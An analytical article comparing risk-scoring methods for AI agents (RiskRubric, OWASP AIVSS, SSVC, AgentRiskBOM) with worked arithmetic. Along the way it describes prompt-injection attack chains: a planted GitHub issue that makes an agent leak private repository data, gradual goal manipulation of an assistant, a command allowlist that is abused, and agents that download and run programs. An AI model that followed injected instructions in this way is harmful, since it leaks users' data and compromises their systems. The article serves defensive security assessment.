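The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to rate AI models from 0 to 100, with a letter grade from A to F. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that RiskRubric would also cover MCP servers and agents. The update drops the "reputation" pillar, which mixed a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour, and adds "excessive agency", which assesses whether a service stays within its scope.

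| Pillar | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy and reliability, each | 20% | 16% |
| Safety and transparency, each | 15% | 16% |
| Excessive agency | none | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | none |

Take a service with 50 for security and 90 for everything else, including the new pillar. If the total is a plain weighted average, the old weights give

0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 90 = 80,

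and the new ones give

0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 90 = 82.

Its score rises by two points because its weakest pillar now counts for less, but the service is no more secure than before. A customer who required a score of at least 81 would now accept it.

The new pillar makes excessive agency count towards the score, which the old formula did not. A service with 90 on every old pillar and 30 for excessive agency would have scored 90 before and now scores 80.4. But high scores on the other pillars can still offset a score of 0. An agent with 0 for excessive agency and 90 for everything else gets 75.6.

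The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on impact, likelihood and the success rates of test attacks. That is better evidence than a list of settings, but averaging afterwards can hide a bad result just as easily. Catteddu also says that the CSA will adjust the scoring to the type of service. This makes sense because an agent can do things a bare model can't, but an 82 for an agent may then mean something different from an 82 for a model. A separate confidence index will show how many scanners contributed to a score.

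### Why sums miss dangerous combinations

The averages above obscure single bad values. Sums and averages also have trouble with risks that arise only when several conditions hold together. The best-known example is what the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes agents with all three as highly vulnerable. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from the same year, also addresses the danger of combining such abilities.

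Suppose a scanner reports each of the three abilities as a medium risk, worth 25 points on Palo Alto Networks' scale. An agent with all three scores 75. An agent with two of them and a deprecated login method also scores 75, but an attacker can't use it to carry out the full sequence. Removing any one of the three abilities breaks the attack, but lowers the score by the same 25 points as replacing the deprecated login method.

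The abilities may not appear as findings, because the agent often needs them to do its job. An assistant that answers support tickets has to read text from strangers and look up customer records. Neither is a mistake, so a scanner that looks for mistakes may not report them. If the example agent did this job, the only part of the trifecta on its list of findings would be permission to send email without approval, for which MCP Scanner deducts 5 points. Palo Alto Networks' list includes access to sensitive knowledge bases as a high risk, but none of its 13 risk types covers all three abilities together.

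An agent can gain the last ability without its team noticing. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* notes that teams often add outbound channels gradually, as they connect agents to more workflows. A summed score rises by the same few points for the third ability as for the first.

The individual tools need not be malicious or faulty. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for abilities that an attacker could chain together to steal private data. They found 1,062 tools with such abilities (8.7 per cent) on 370 servers (27.2 per cent). A user who installs several servers therefore has a fair chance of including some of these tools.

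SARS includes a dimension called chain amplification that is meant to account for combinations, and its designers cite Willison and Meta in support of it. But the judge rates each skill without knowing what else the user has installed. That rating is then added to the sum, where it contributes at most 2.2 points.

### Scanners that check the whole toolset

A scanner can instead examine everything an agent has and look for the combination directly. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, does this with toxic flow analysis. The method graphs the possible sequences of tool calls and marks each tool with properties such as how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then scores the sequences that would lead to a security violation. Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a planted GitHub issue that led an agent to leak private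 repository data. Its announcement gives no figures for how often the analysis is right.

Snyk's *Agent Scan* looks for toxic flows among the agents, MCP servers and skills on a machine, and can repeat the scan at regular intervals. To list a local server's tools, it has to start the server by running whatever command the configuration contains. Snyk therefore recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox.

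*owasp-mcp-scan*, a smaller open-source project by CodingSelim, grades MCP servers from A to F and gives an F for any critical finding. It found the trifecta in `firecrawl-mcp`, a server with 26 tools, but it looks for the three abilities only within a single server. In its published results, a Slack server that can read private messages and post gets a C. The search server `tavily-mcp`, which brings in untrusted content and can send data out, gets an F for three high-severity findings. Neither server has the whole trifecta, but an agent connected to both does, and scanning each server separately would not report it.

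The check may also miss combinations inside a single server. A GitHub server in the same results gets a D for two medium findings and has no critical ones, although Invariant Labs' demonstration used GitHub.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often a combination rule fires and how often it is right. They labelled 1,520 ClawHub skills with eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. More than half of the skills matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 were individually safe by this standard, but 22.25 per cent of their 211,575 possible pairs contained a forbidden combination.

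Most of those matches were false alarms. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of them, and the researchers estimated that 18.2 per cent were real risks (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 27.4). The main scanner assigns capabilities by matching text patterns, so it may count a skill that only mentions the network as able to use it. The estimate still implies about 14,400 real combinations in the sample, and a scanner that looks at one skill at a time would miss them all.

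Whether an agent acts on a dangerous combination of skills depends heavily on its model. In a test on selected skill pairs, the researchers asked agents to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the task in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that varied only the installed skills, agents complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the skill pairs caused the behaviour. It also used direct requests, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would handle instructions hidden in a web page.

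### Products and worst paths

The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate score for AI systems that multiplies ratings for system criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius instead of adding them. The Alliance notes that a small improvement in one factor can reduce the total considerably.

For the trifecta, a designer could rate each of the three abilities from 0 to 3 and multiply the ratings. An agent with 3 for private data, 3 for untrusted content and no way to send data out would score 0, while an agent with 2 for each would score 8. Adding the ratings would give both agents 6. Multiplying fits the attack better because the attack needs all three abilities, and the product is zero when any one is missing.

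That is also its main weakness. If the scanner misses one outbound channel, the product indicates no risk, whereas a sum would still reflect the other two abilities. The product of these three ratings also doesn't cover other kinds of harm. An agent that can delete a production database is dangerous even if it can't send data anywhere. And since the ratings are ordinal, the result depends on which numbers are arbitrarily assigned to them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the same two agents would get 16 and 27, and the first would no longer look safe.

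A worst-path rule scores each route from untrusted content through private data to an outbound channel, and reports the highest score. Unlike with an average, adding harmless tools can't improve the result. The rule can also account for controls along a route. Requiring approval for email would improve the score for that route, but the overall score would stay high as long as the route through the shell was open.

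Checking every possible set of tools would be impractical, since a server with 26 tools has about 67 million subsets. A scanner can instead label each tool as a source of untrusted content, a source of private data or a way to send data out, and then look for routes that connect the three. The result depends on the accuracy of the labels. A rule that gave an F for every dangerous combination would be wrong about four times in five with an error rate like the one Wang and colleagues measured.

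For this risk, a worst-path rule is still better than a sum, provided a person reviews the route before the rule blocks a release. The scanner can list the tools involved, so the reviewer can check whether the route exists and which link is easiest to remove. Wang and colleagues built a checker that works this way at installation. It tests the user's whole set of skills against the ten forbidden combinations in under a millisecond and shows which pairs are responsible.

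## OWASP AIVSS: a formula for the severity of one finding

Most of the scores described so far start from severity labels already assigned to the findings. Changing one label from high to critical lowered the example agent's score from 72 to 47. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, offers a formula for working out the label, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It takes the standard severity score for a software flaw and raises it according to what the affected agent can do.

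AIVSS scores each finding from 0 to 10 and has no total for the whole agent. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

### CVSS, the score underneath

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. For example, CVE-2025-6514 has a score of 9.6. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes it as a flaw in widely used MCP infrastructure that lets an attacker run code remotely.

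To score a flaw, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions, called metrics. Some cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take part. The others cover damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of the systems connected to it.

Version 4.0 of CVSS sorts the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity. Experts have scored each group, and the calculator looks up that score in a table. If the flaw is milder than the worst case in its group, the calculator lowers the score slightly. The score is therefore an expert judgement about a type of flaw, and doesn't measure how much damage the flaw has done or how likely an attack is.

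AIVSS accepts only CVSS version 4.0 scores, so a team that starts from a published CVSS score has to check which version produced it. The previous version, 3.1, had a single metric, Scope, for whether the damage spreads. Version 4.0 rates the damage to connected systems separately. OWASP considers this especially important for agents, because an attacker who compromises one agent can often reach other agents and services through it.

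### Ten factors for the agent

OWASP uses the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 to explain why CVSS needs an addition. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

AIVSS rates ten characteristics of the agent. Each gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if fully present.

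| Factor | What earns 0 | What earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
| Context | No use of its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive decisions |
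| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Static configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

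An assessor can find several of these factors in the agent's configuration. Permission rules largely determine autonomy, connected servers supply tools, and memory files provide persistence. The same flaw can therefore get a higher score under looser settings. None of the penalty formulas in the earlier sections accounts for this.

The ten factors count equally. Long-term memory adds as much to the sum as acting without approval in production.

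### The equation

OWASP first calculates an uplift, the part of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 that the agent's characteristics fill:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier.

The threat multiplier depends on how far exploits have developed. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to 1, because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, so an attacker can use a published example almost immediately.

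The final score adds the uplift to the CVSS score and then allows for protective measures:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation that the team has validated. The default is 1.00.

In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that is open to the internet. The agent has access to internal code-generation tools and uses them to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. The agent gets 0.5 for persistence and self-modification and 1 for each of the other eight factors, so its factor sum is 9.0. The uplift is

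(10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52,

and the score is 9.9, which is Critical. Partial mitigation would bring it down to 8.2, or High, and strong mitigation to 6.6, or Medium.

### The figure of 0.67

OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that came from "framework design consensus", and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. If the value rose only to 0.71, the tool-misuse example with strong mitigation would score 7.0 and become High.

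The choice also limits which labels are possible. The highest score before mitigation is 10, so a finding can score at most 6.7 with strong mitigation and 8.3 with partial mitigation. An assessor who marks the mitigation as strong therefore rules out both High and Critical, however bad the flaw is.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor under the final score, but this is true only before mitigation. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse flaw falls from 9.4 to 6.6. That may be right if the mitigation works, and OWASP counts mitigation as strong only if the controls are effective, validated and enforceable under real conditions. But the formula applies the same reduction whether the controls prevent the attack or only limit the damage afterwards.

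A control can even help an attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that approved commands such as `git branch` ran malicious code. Cursor's list of approved commands made this easier, because the agent could run those commands without asking. AIVSS scores narrowly scoped or allowlisted tools 0.5 instead of 1, so a list like this could lower the score of a flaw that it makes easier to exploit.

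### Bunching near the top

The formula leaves little room for differences between findings on a powerful agent. With a factor sum of 9.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift fills 87.3 per cent of the distance to 10:

AIVSS = CVSS + 0.873 × (10 − CVSS) = 0.127 × CVSS + 8.73.

If an assessor gives every finding on such an agent the same factor values, every score before mitigation falls between 8.7 and 10. Each extra CVSS point adds only 0.127 to the score, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated Critical.

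| Factor sum | Formula, with threat multiplier 0.97 | CVSS 2.1 | CVSS 5.8 | CVSS 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.806 × CVSS + 1.94 | 3.6 (Low) | 6.6 (Medium) | 9.5 (Critical) |
| 5.0 | 0.515 × CVSS + 4.85 | 5.9 (Medium) | 7.8 (High) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| 9.0 | 0.127 × CVSS + 8.73 | 9.0 (Critical) | 9.5 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |

In the extreme case, where an agent has a factor sum of 10 and attackers already exploit the flaw, the CVSS score has no effect and the result is always 10.0.

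Suppose the example agent has a factor sum of 7.0, and an assessor gives its shell access a CVSS score of 8.0, its two medium findings 5.0 each and its three housekeeping findings 2.0 each. Their AIVSS scores are 9.4, 8.4 and 7.4 respectively. Even a housekeeping finding such as an unused tool now counts as High, so a release gate that blocks on any high finding would hold back the agent until the team had dealt with all six.

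Assessors can reduce the bunching by choosing factor values separately for each finding. OWASP describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability, and its examples sometimes omit characteristics that the attack doesn't use. But the table of factors describes what the agent can do, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the agent's memory is relevant to a flaw in one of its tools.

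Even with separate values, the scores of OWASP's ten worked examples are close together. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat findings in the same band as equally urgent, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for top priority.

The threat multiplier affects only the uplift, so evidence of real attacks can raise the scores of minor flaws a lot but hardly helps to separate severe ones. On the agent with a factor sum of 9.0, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets 9.7 if it is theoretical and 9.9 if attackers already use it. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, the two results are 5.7 and 9.2.

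### When a minor flaw scores 7.1

OWASP's example of goal manipulation starts with a CVSS score of only 2.1. An attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant through a series of prompts, and the assistant begins to give inaccurate answers without setting off any alarms. Its factor sum is 6.5, with full marks for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half marks for autonomy. The score is

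2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1,

which is High. More than two thirds of it comes from the agent.

In such cases, OWASP advises teams to constrain the agent instead of concentrating on a patch. They can reduce its autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. If the team limited this assistant's memory to a single session and required a person to approve every action, the factor sum would fall to 5.5 and the AIVSS score to 6.3, which is Medium. Removing all ten characteristics would bring the AIVSS score back to 2.1. Lowering only the CVSS score, even to 0, would leave the AIVSS score at 6.3 or higher.

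That last figure shows a weakness in the formula. A flaw that does no harm should not be a medium risk, and a patch that fully removes a flaw closes the finding, whatever the factor sum. The advice is still good for prompt injection, because no complete patch exists. A language model reads its instructions and any outside text as one stream, and Help Net Security explains that developers have no reliable way to mark which parts are commands. They can only limit what a misled agent can do.

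For severe flaws, the same measures barely lower the score. If the team in the tool-misuse example cut the agent's factor sum from 9.0 to 2.0, the score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.5. The team could lower it further by rating the damage to connected systems lower in CVSS, or by counting the restrictions as mitigation, but then the same restriction could count two or three times. OWASP asks assessors to rate damage to connected systems by what the agent can reach through its tools and other agents, and also to rate tools and coordination with other agents as factors.

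To follow OWASP's advice, a team also needs to see the parts of the score. OWASP's examples of retained administrator credentials and a compromised software library both score 9.7. The first has a CVSS score of 8.7 plus 1.0 for agent-related risk, and the second has a CVSS score of 9.3 plus 0.4. In version 0.8, the final number is the main output, and recording the CVSS score and factor sum beside it is optional.

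### What an ordinal scale allows

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so an average of several scores isn't meaningful. OWASP also tells users to ignore differences within a band, such as 9.4 versus 9.7, but to act on differences that cross a boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2.

The formula breaks this rule in calculating the score. It adds ten ordinal ratings, subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the results. All of these operations are valid only if the distances between the ratings are meaningful.

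AIVSS counts a partial rating as 0.5, but nothing in the definitions puts "partial" exactly halfway between "none" and "full". Suppose two agents both have a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, and the first has five partial ratings while the second has two full ones. Their factor sums are 2.5 and 2.0, and their scores are 7.0 (High) and 6.8 (Medium). If a partial rating were worth 0.3, the first agent's factor sum would be 1.5 and its score 6.6, below the second agent's 6.8. The choice of value therefore changes which agent scores higher, even though 0.3 and 0.5 both preserve the order of the three ratings.

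Multiplying by 0.67 has the same problem. OWASP describes it as a reduction of up to 33 per cent, but the score is ordinal, so lowering it by a third doesn't mean that the harm falls by a third.

Even if a report gives only the severity band, the band still depends on the arithmetic that produced the score. OWASP takes the band boundaries from CVSS for consistency, but states that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable to CVSS scores. A boundary at 7.0 may be a sensible convention, but the difference between 6.9 and 7.0 is no better founded than the difference between 9.4 and 9.5.

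Raising the CVSS score or any factor never lowers the result, so a finding that is at least as bad as another on every input cannot rank as less severe, though both can receive the same score. When one finding has the worse flaw and the other has the more powerful agent, their order can depend on the numbers that OWASP chose.

A designer could respect the ordinal scale by replacing the sum with a table. Experts would put the four CVSS bands along one side and three levels of agent power along the other, and assign a severity to each of the twelve combinations. Critics could dispute a single entry, such as whether a medium flaw in a powerful agent is critical. CVSS 4.0 already works partly like this, since its experts score groups of cases, although it too adjusts the result with arithmetic. The table would still depend on judgement, and somebody would have to define the three levels, but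 nobody would have to assume that five partial ratings are worse than two full ones.

### How much assessors disagree

Even a perfect formula would depend on consistent ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), an online survey of 196 people who use CVSS professionally, found that they disagreed on three of its metrics: how the attacker reaches the system, whether a user has to take part, and whether the damage spreads. CVSS is supposed to give the same result whoever does the rating, but they disagreed even on very common flaws, including cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

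Version 4.0 replaced the third of these metrics, Scope, but kept the other two, which AIVSS inherits. OWASP's own examples show how ambiguous user interaction can be. In one scenario, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. OWASP rated the user's participation as active in both an earlier edition of AIVSS and version 0.8. In the earlier edition the user is the attacker, who has to present the false identity, while in version 0.8 it is the chief executive, who has to engage with it.

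The survey's respondents were inconsistent in rating minor security deficiencies, such as a missing protection on a browser cookie, and some commented on whether CVSS suits these deficiencies. Configuration findings, such as an unpinned package or a broad permission rule, are similar. They make an attack easier or more damaging but are not themselves flaws in the code, so an assessor has to imagine the attack before answering questions about its complexity and impact.

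Ratings of the agent factors vary too. For self-modification, the rubric reserves a 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. OWASP gives 0.5 to the tool-misuse agent, which can generate and run code, but 1 to a public relations agent because it retrieves text from a poisoned database. The public relations agent scores 8.9, and another half point on any factor would have raised it to 9.1, which is Critical.

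The choice of method can affect a severity rating as much as the choice of assessor. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to systems built on language models with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, a method separate from AIVSS. The OWASP ratings were higher in most cases, and six threats were rated Critical under OWASP but none under CVSS. The two methods use different factors. CVSS includes whether a user has to take part, while the OWASP rating includes the attacker's motive and whether anybody could trace the attack.

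To compare its view of the ten agent risks with expert opinion, OWASP asked contributors in December 2025 to rank them by severity. They ranked access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and by goal manipulation. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, and interaction with critical systems comes seventh. This gives the formula little support, although the comparison is rough because the contributors ranked whole categories and the formula scored one scenario from each.

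OWASP nevertheless treats the survey as a validation signal. The average rankings were close together, and OWASP takes this as support for a score with many interdependent factors. But averages also end up close together when experts disagree, so this is weak evidence that the formula is right.

### A trend across two versions

The earlier edition of AIVSS used a different equation:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier.

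The earlier formula gave the flaw and the agent equal weight, so a low factor sum for the agent could pull down the score of a severe flaw. In the supply-chain example, an attacker plants code in a software library and takes over the whole machine when the agent starts. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3, but the factor sum was only 1.0, so the final score was 5.0, or Medium. OWASP argued at the time that the low factor sum "correctly moderates" the high CVSS score. In version 0.8, nearly the same scenario scores 9.7.

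| Scenario | CVSS | Earlier edition | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 (High) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Orchestration exploit | 8.3, later 9.4 | 7.2 (High) | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.8 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
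| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 (Low) | 7.1 (High) |

Every score rose, by between 1.2 and 4.7 points, and the number of Critical examples went from none to seven. A team charting these ten findings would have seen its scores get much worse in March 2026, even though its agents hadn't changed. Such a jump is a series break, meaning that it comes from a change in how the scores are measured.

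OWASP changed both the formula and the ratings. For the supply-chain example, the new formula gives 9.4 even with the old factor sum, so the formula accounts for most of the rise from 5.0. The rest comes from the factor sum, which OWASP raised from 1.0 to 6.5. For the orchestration example, OWASP also raised the CVSS score from 8.3 to 9.4.

One important improvement in the new formula is that a complete takeover no longer looks moderate just because the agent is simple. But the old scores aren't evidence of what the right values are. The earlier edition states that OWASP adjusted the factor sums to align with a ranking it had already specified, so the examples were bound to reproduce that ranking.

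Some researchers still use the older method. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, scores 48 threats with version 0.5 and finds that eight reach High in at least one of the system designs it examines. It defends the average by arguing that both inputs run from 0 to 10, so the result stays in that range and gives them equal weight. But a shared range doesn't give the inputs a common unit. The mean of a temperature and an exam mark is meaningless even if both run from 0 to 100.

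The AIVSS version would affect that study's conclusions. In one calculation, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 gets an AIVSS score of 6.3 (Medium), which implies a factor sum of 4.0. With the same inputs and no mitigation, version 0.8 gives 9.3 (Critical). Anyone comparing AIVSS scores from different reports therefore has to check the version first.

The earlier edition suggested using its scores as a baseline for tracking security over time. Version 0.8 still calls for regular reassessment of agents, but it warns against averaging scores, which rules out the simplest trend line, the mean score of all open findings. Products such as Palo Alto Networks' agent scanner average scores anyway. A mean would mislead even if the scale were not ordinal. If an agent has two findings, scored 9.9 and 7.1, the mean is 8.5, and fixing the 7.1 finding raises it to 9.9.

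A safer record would include the number of open findings in each band and the CVSS metrics and factor ratings behind every score. When OWASP changes the formula, the team can then recalculate the old scores and see which changes come from the agent rather than the formula. Small differences in score near a boundary can still change the counts, and almost every finding on a very powerful agent may stay Critical until the team reduces the agent's powers.

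### Decision trees that end in an action

Severity bands rate how bad a finding is but don't specify what to do about it. OWASP is working on a complement to AIVSS that uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In SSVC, an assessor answers a short series of questions about a flaw, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action. Organisations with different responsibilities can use different trees.

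OWASP has opened a draft for contributions. A small tree for risky permissions, invented here to show the method, could have three questions:

1. Can text from outsiders reach the agent? If not, review the permission at the next routine check.
2. If so, can the agent use it to reach secrets or live systems? If not, fix it in the next release.
3. If so, does a person approve each use? If so, fix it in the next release. If not, remove the permission now.

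Suppose the example agent has unrestricted shell access, answers support tickets and runs on an administrator's laptop. Customers write the tickets, so outside text reaches the agent. The laptop holds passwords, so a shell command can reach secrets. An allow rule lets the agent run commands without approval. Under these conditions, the tree's result for the shell access is "remove the permission now".

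If the team fixes the agent's five other problems, these answers and the action stay the same, although the same fixes raised the agent's score under MCP Scanner's penalties. If the team instead replaces the allow rule with an ask rule, the third answer changes, and the team can wait until the next release to remove the shell. If a developer later approves a command permanently, the tree again requires immediate removal for that command.

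The tree needs no number for a partial rating and never adds unlike things. It still contains judgements, such as the assumption that human approval makes it safe to wait. A critic can see that assumption in the third question and object to it, which is harder with a figure like 0.67. But the tree does not rank findings that end in the same action, so a team with forty permissions to remove immediately would need another way to decide which to remove first.

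Decision trees such as SSVC also need people who know the system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four rating systems on 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly security updates. The CVSS scores came from a public database, but for SSVC a security team with two years of experience in the method had to assess each vulnerability. An agent scanner could answer some questions automatically, such as whether an ask rule covers the shell, but it would be harder to automate checking whether the laptop holds important passwords.

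OWASP intends teams to use AIVSS and SSVC together, with the SSVC decision tree turning severity bands into decisions. If the tree starts with the AIVSS band, findings will still be bunched together. For an agent with a factor sum of 9.0, almost every finding without mitigation would enter the Critical branch. The tree would separate those findings better if it branched on what the agent can access, whether it reads outside text and whether its actions need approval. The assessor already has to look up most of that information for the AIVSS factors.

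## AgentRiskBOM: scoring an agent's authority and comparing its versions

OWASP's formula starts with a flaw and raises its score according to what the affected agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM*, a paper from June 2026, scores only what the agent can do, so an agent with no scanner findings still gets a score. That makes sense for the support assistant described earlier, whose risky abilities are part of its job. The paper describes a record of an agent's authority, a risk score computed from that record, and a program that compares the records of two versions of an agent.

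### What the record contains

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Many software makers produce one for the packages in a program, and newer formats cover AI models and their training data. Such a list can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

The AgentRiskBOM record is a structured file with ten groups of fields. They cover the agent's owner, model and prompts, as well as its tools, memory, data sources, sandboxing, approval rules, logs and interactions with other agents. Each tool has an entry for its source, permissions, side effects and risk tier. A team can replace a confidential prompt with its hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and can mark a field as unknown. These options make the format easier to adopt, but the paper doesn't explain how an unknown field affects the score.

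*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposed an "Agent Bill of Materials" two months before AgentRiskBOM, with a sample entry for a file server that is allowed to read one folder and write to another. That proposal was only a concept, while AgentRiskBOM comes with a file format and a command-line program that validates, scores and compares records.

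### Six inputs and one score

The score runs to 100, with higher values for riskier agents, and has six inputs:

- how far the agent acts without a person (its autonomy level)
- the highest risk tier among its tools
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to outside systems
- how long its memory lasts
- weak governance, which gets worse if powerful tools lack approval gates, logs are missing, there is no emergency stop, prompt changes are uncontrolled, or credentials are too broad.

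Fixed rules turn these inputs into a number. The paper calls the score transparent, but readers can't recompute any agent's score because the paper doesn't give the weights, define the levels of autonomy and tool risk, or state where each band begins.

The second input to the score follows a worst-value rule, so it depends only on the agent's highest tool tier. In the example agent from the earlier sections, the unrestricted shell would presumably set that tier, and fixing the other five problems would not change this input. Under MCP Scanner's penalties, the same five fixes gained the agent 13 points. Adding a second tool as dangerous as the shell would not change the input either.

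### One High score and seven high-risk agents

The researchers wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider, the document-search agent PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system MetaGPT. The mean score was 53.5. AutoGPT had the highest score, 71.0, because of its autonomy (level A4), its tools (tier T5) and its access to internal data. It was the only agent in the High band. The other twelve were Moderate or Elevated, and none was Low or Critical.

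The paper also plots each agent's autonomy against its highest tool tier. Seven of the 13 agents had at least A3 for autonomy and T4 for tools, which the paper treats as the high-risk quadrant. Of those seven, only AutoGPT was labelled High, so a manager who looked only at agents with that label would miss the other six.

As with the lethal trifecta, a score that adds its inputs can hide this combination. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 100 and the score is their average. An agent with 80 for autonomy, 100 for tools and 30 for each of the other four inputs scores 50, the same as an agent with 50 for everything. The first agent can do drastic things with little supervision, but its short memory and less sensitive data pull the average down. Those two limits reduce the risk of data theft but don't stop the agent from deleting a production system.

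The two-axis chart puts more than half of the agents in the high-risk quadrant and can't rank them. Its limits of A3 and T4 are also as much a judgement as the limits of the bands. AgentRiskBOM describes the high-risk quadrant as a signal for which deployments to review first. A team could use the chart to choose agents for review and the score to rank them.

Another option is to base the risk tier on the worst dimensions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates a hypothetical tool-using agent whose average score is only 2.08. The agent is still in the High tier because it scores 3 on two dimensions, the reach of its systems and the paths by which data can leave.

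### Two scorers that agree on order but not on labels

To check that its results did not depend on a single formula, AgentRiskBOM scored the same 13 agents again with a method that adds penalties and uses different weights. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. Each method assigns one of five labels, and the labels matched for six of the 13 agents (46 per cent).

A rank correlation compares only the order in which two lists rank the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A label depends on which fixed band a score falls in. In the invented example below, each band is 20 points wide, and the second scorer gives every agent 20 points less than the first.

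| Agent | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| P | 72 (High) | 52 (Elevated) |
| Q | 65 (High) | 45 (Elevated) |
| R | 55 (Elevated) | 35 (Moderate) |
| S | 45 (Elevated) | 25 (Moderate) |

The two scorers rank the agents in the same order (a rank correlation of 1), but no agent gets the same label from both. A team deciding which agent to review first would get the same answer from either scorer. However, a release gate that blocks every agent labeled High would block two agents under the first scorer and none under the second.

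Something similar happened between versions 2 and 3 of CVSS, which Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared on 113 flaws in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*. The subscores for how easy a flaw is to exploit had a rank correlation of 0.86, although their mean fell from 8.26 to 2.89 because version 3 uses a much shorter scale for them. The mean overall score rose from 6.37 (Medium in today's bands) to 7.55 (High). One flaw moved by 5.7 points.

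AgentRiskBOM's own figures show a weaker correlation than the invented example. With 13 agents, a correlation of 0.73 means an agent's positions in the two rankings typically differ by almost three places. The sample is also small, so even if the 13 agents were chosen at random, a standard approximation would put the true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.9.

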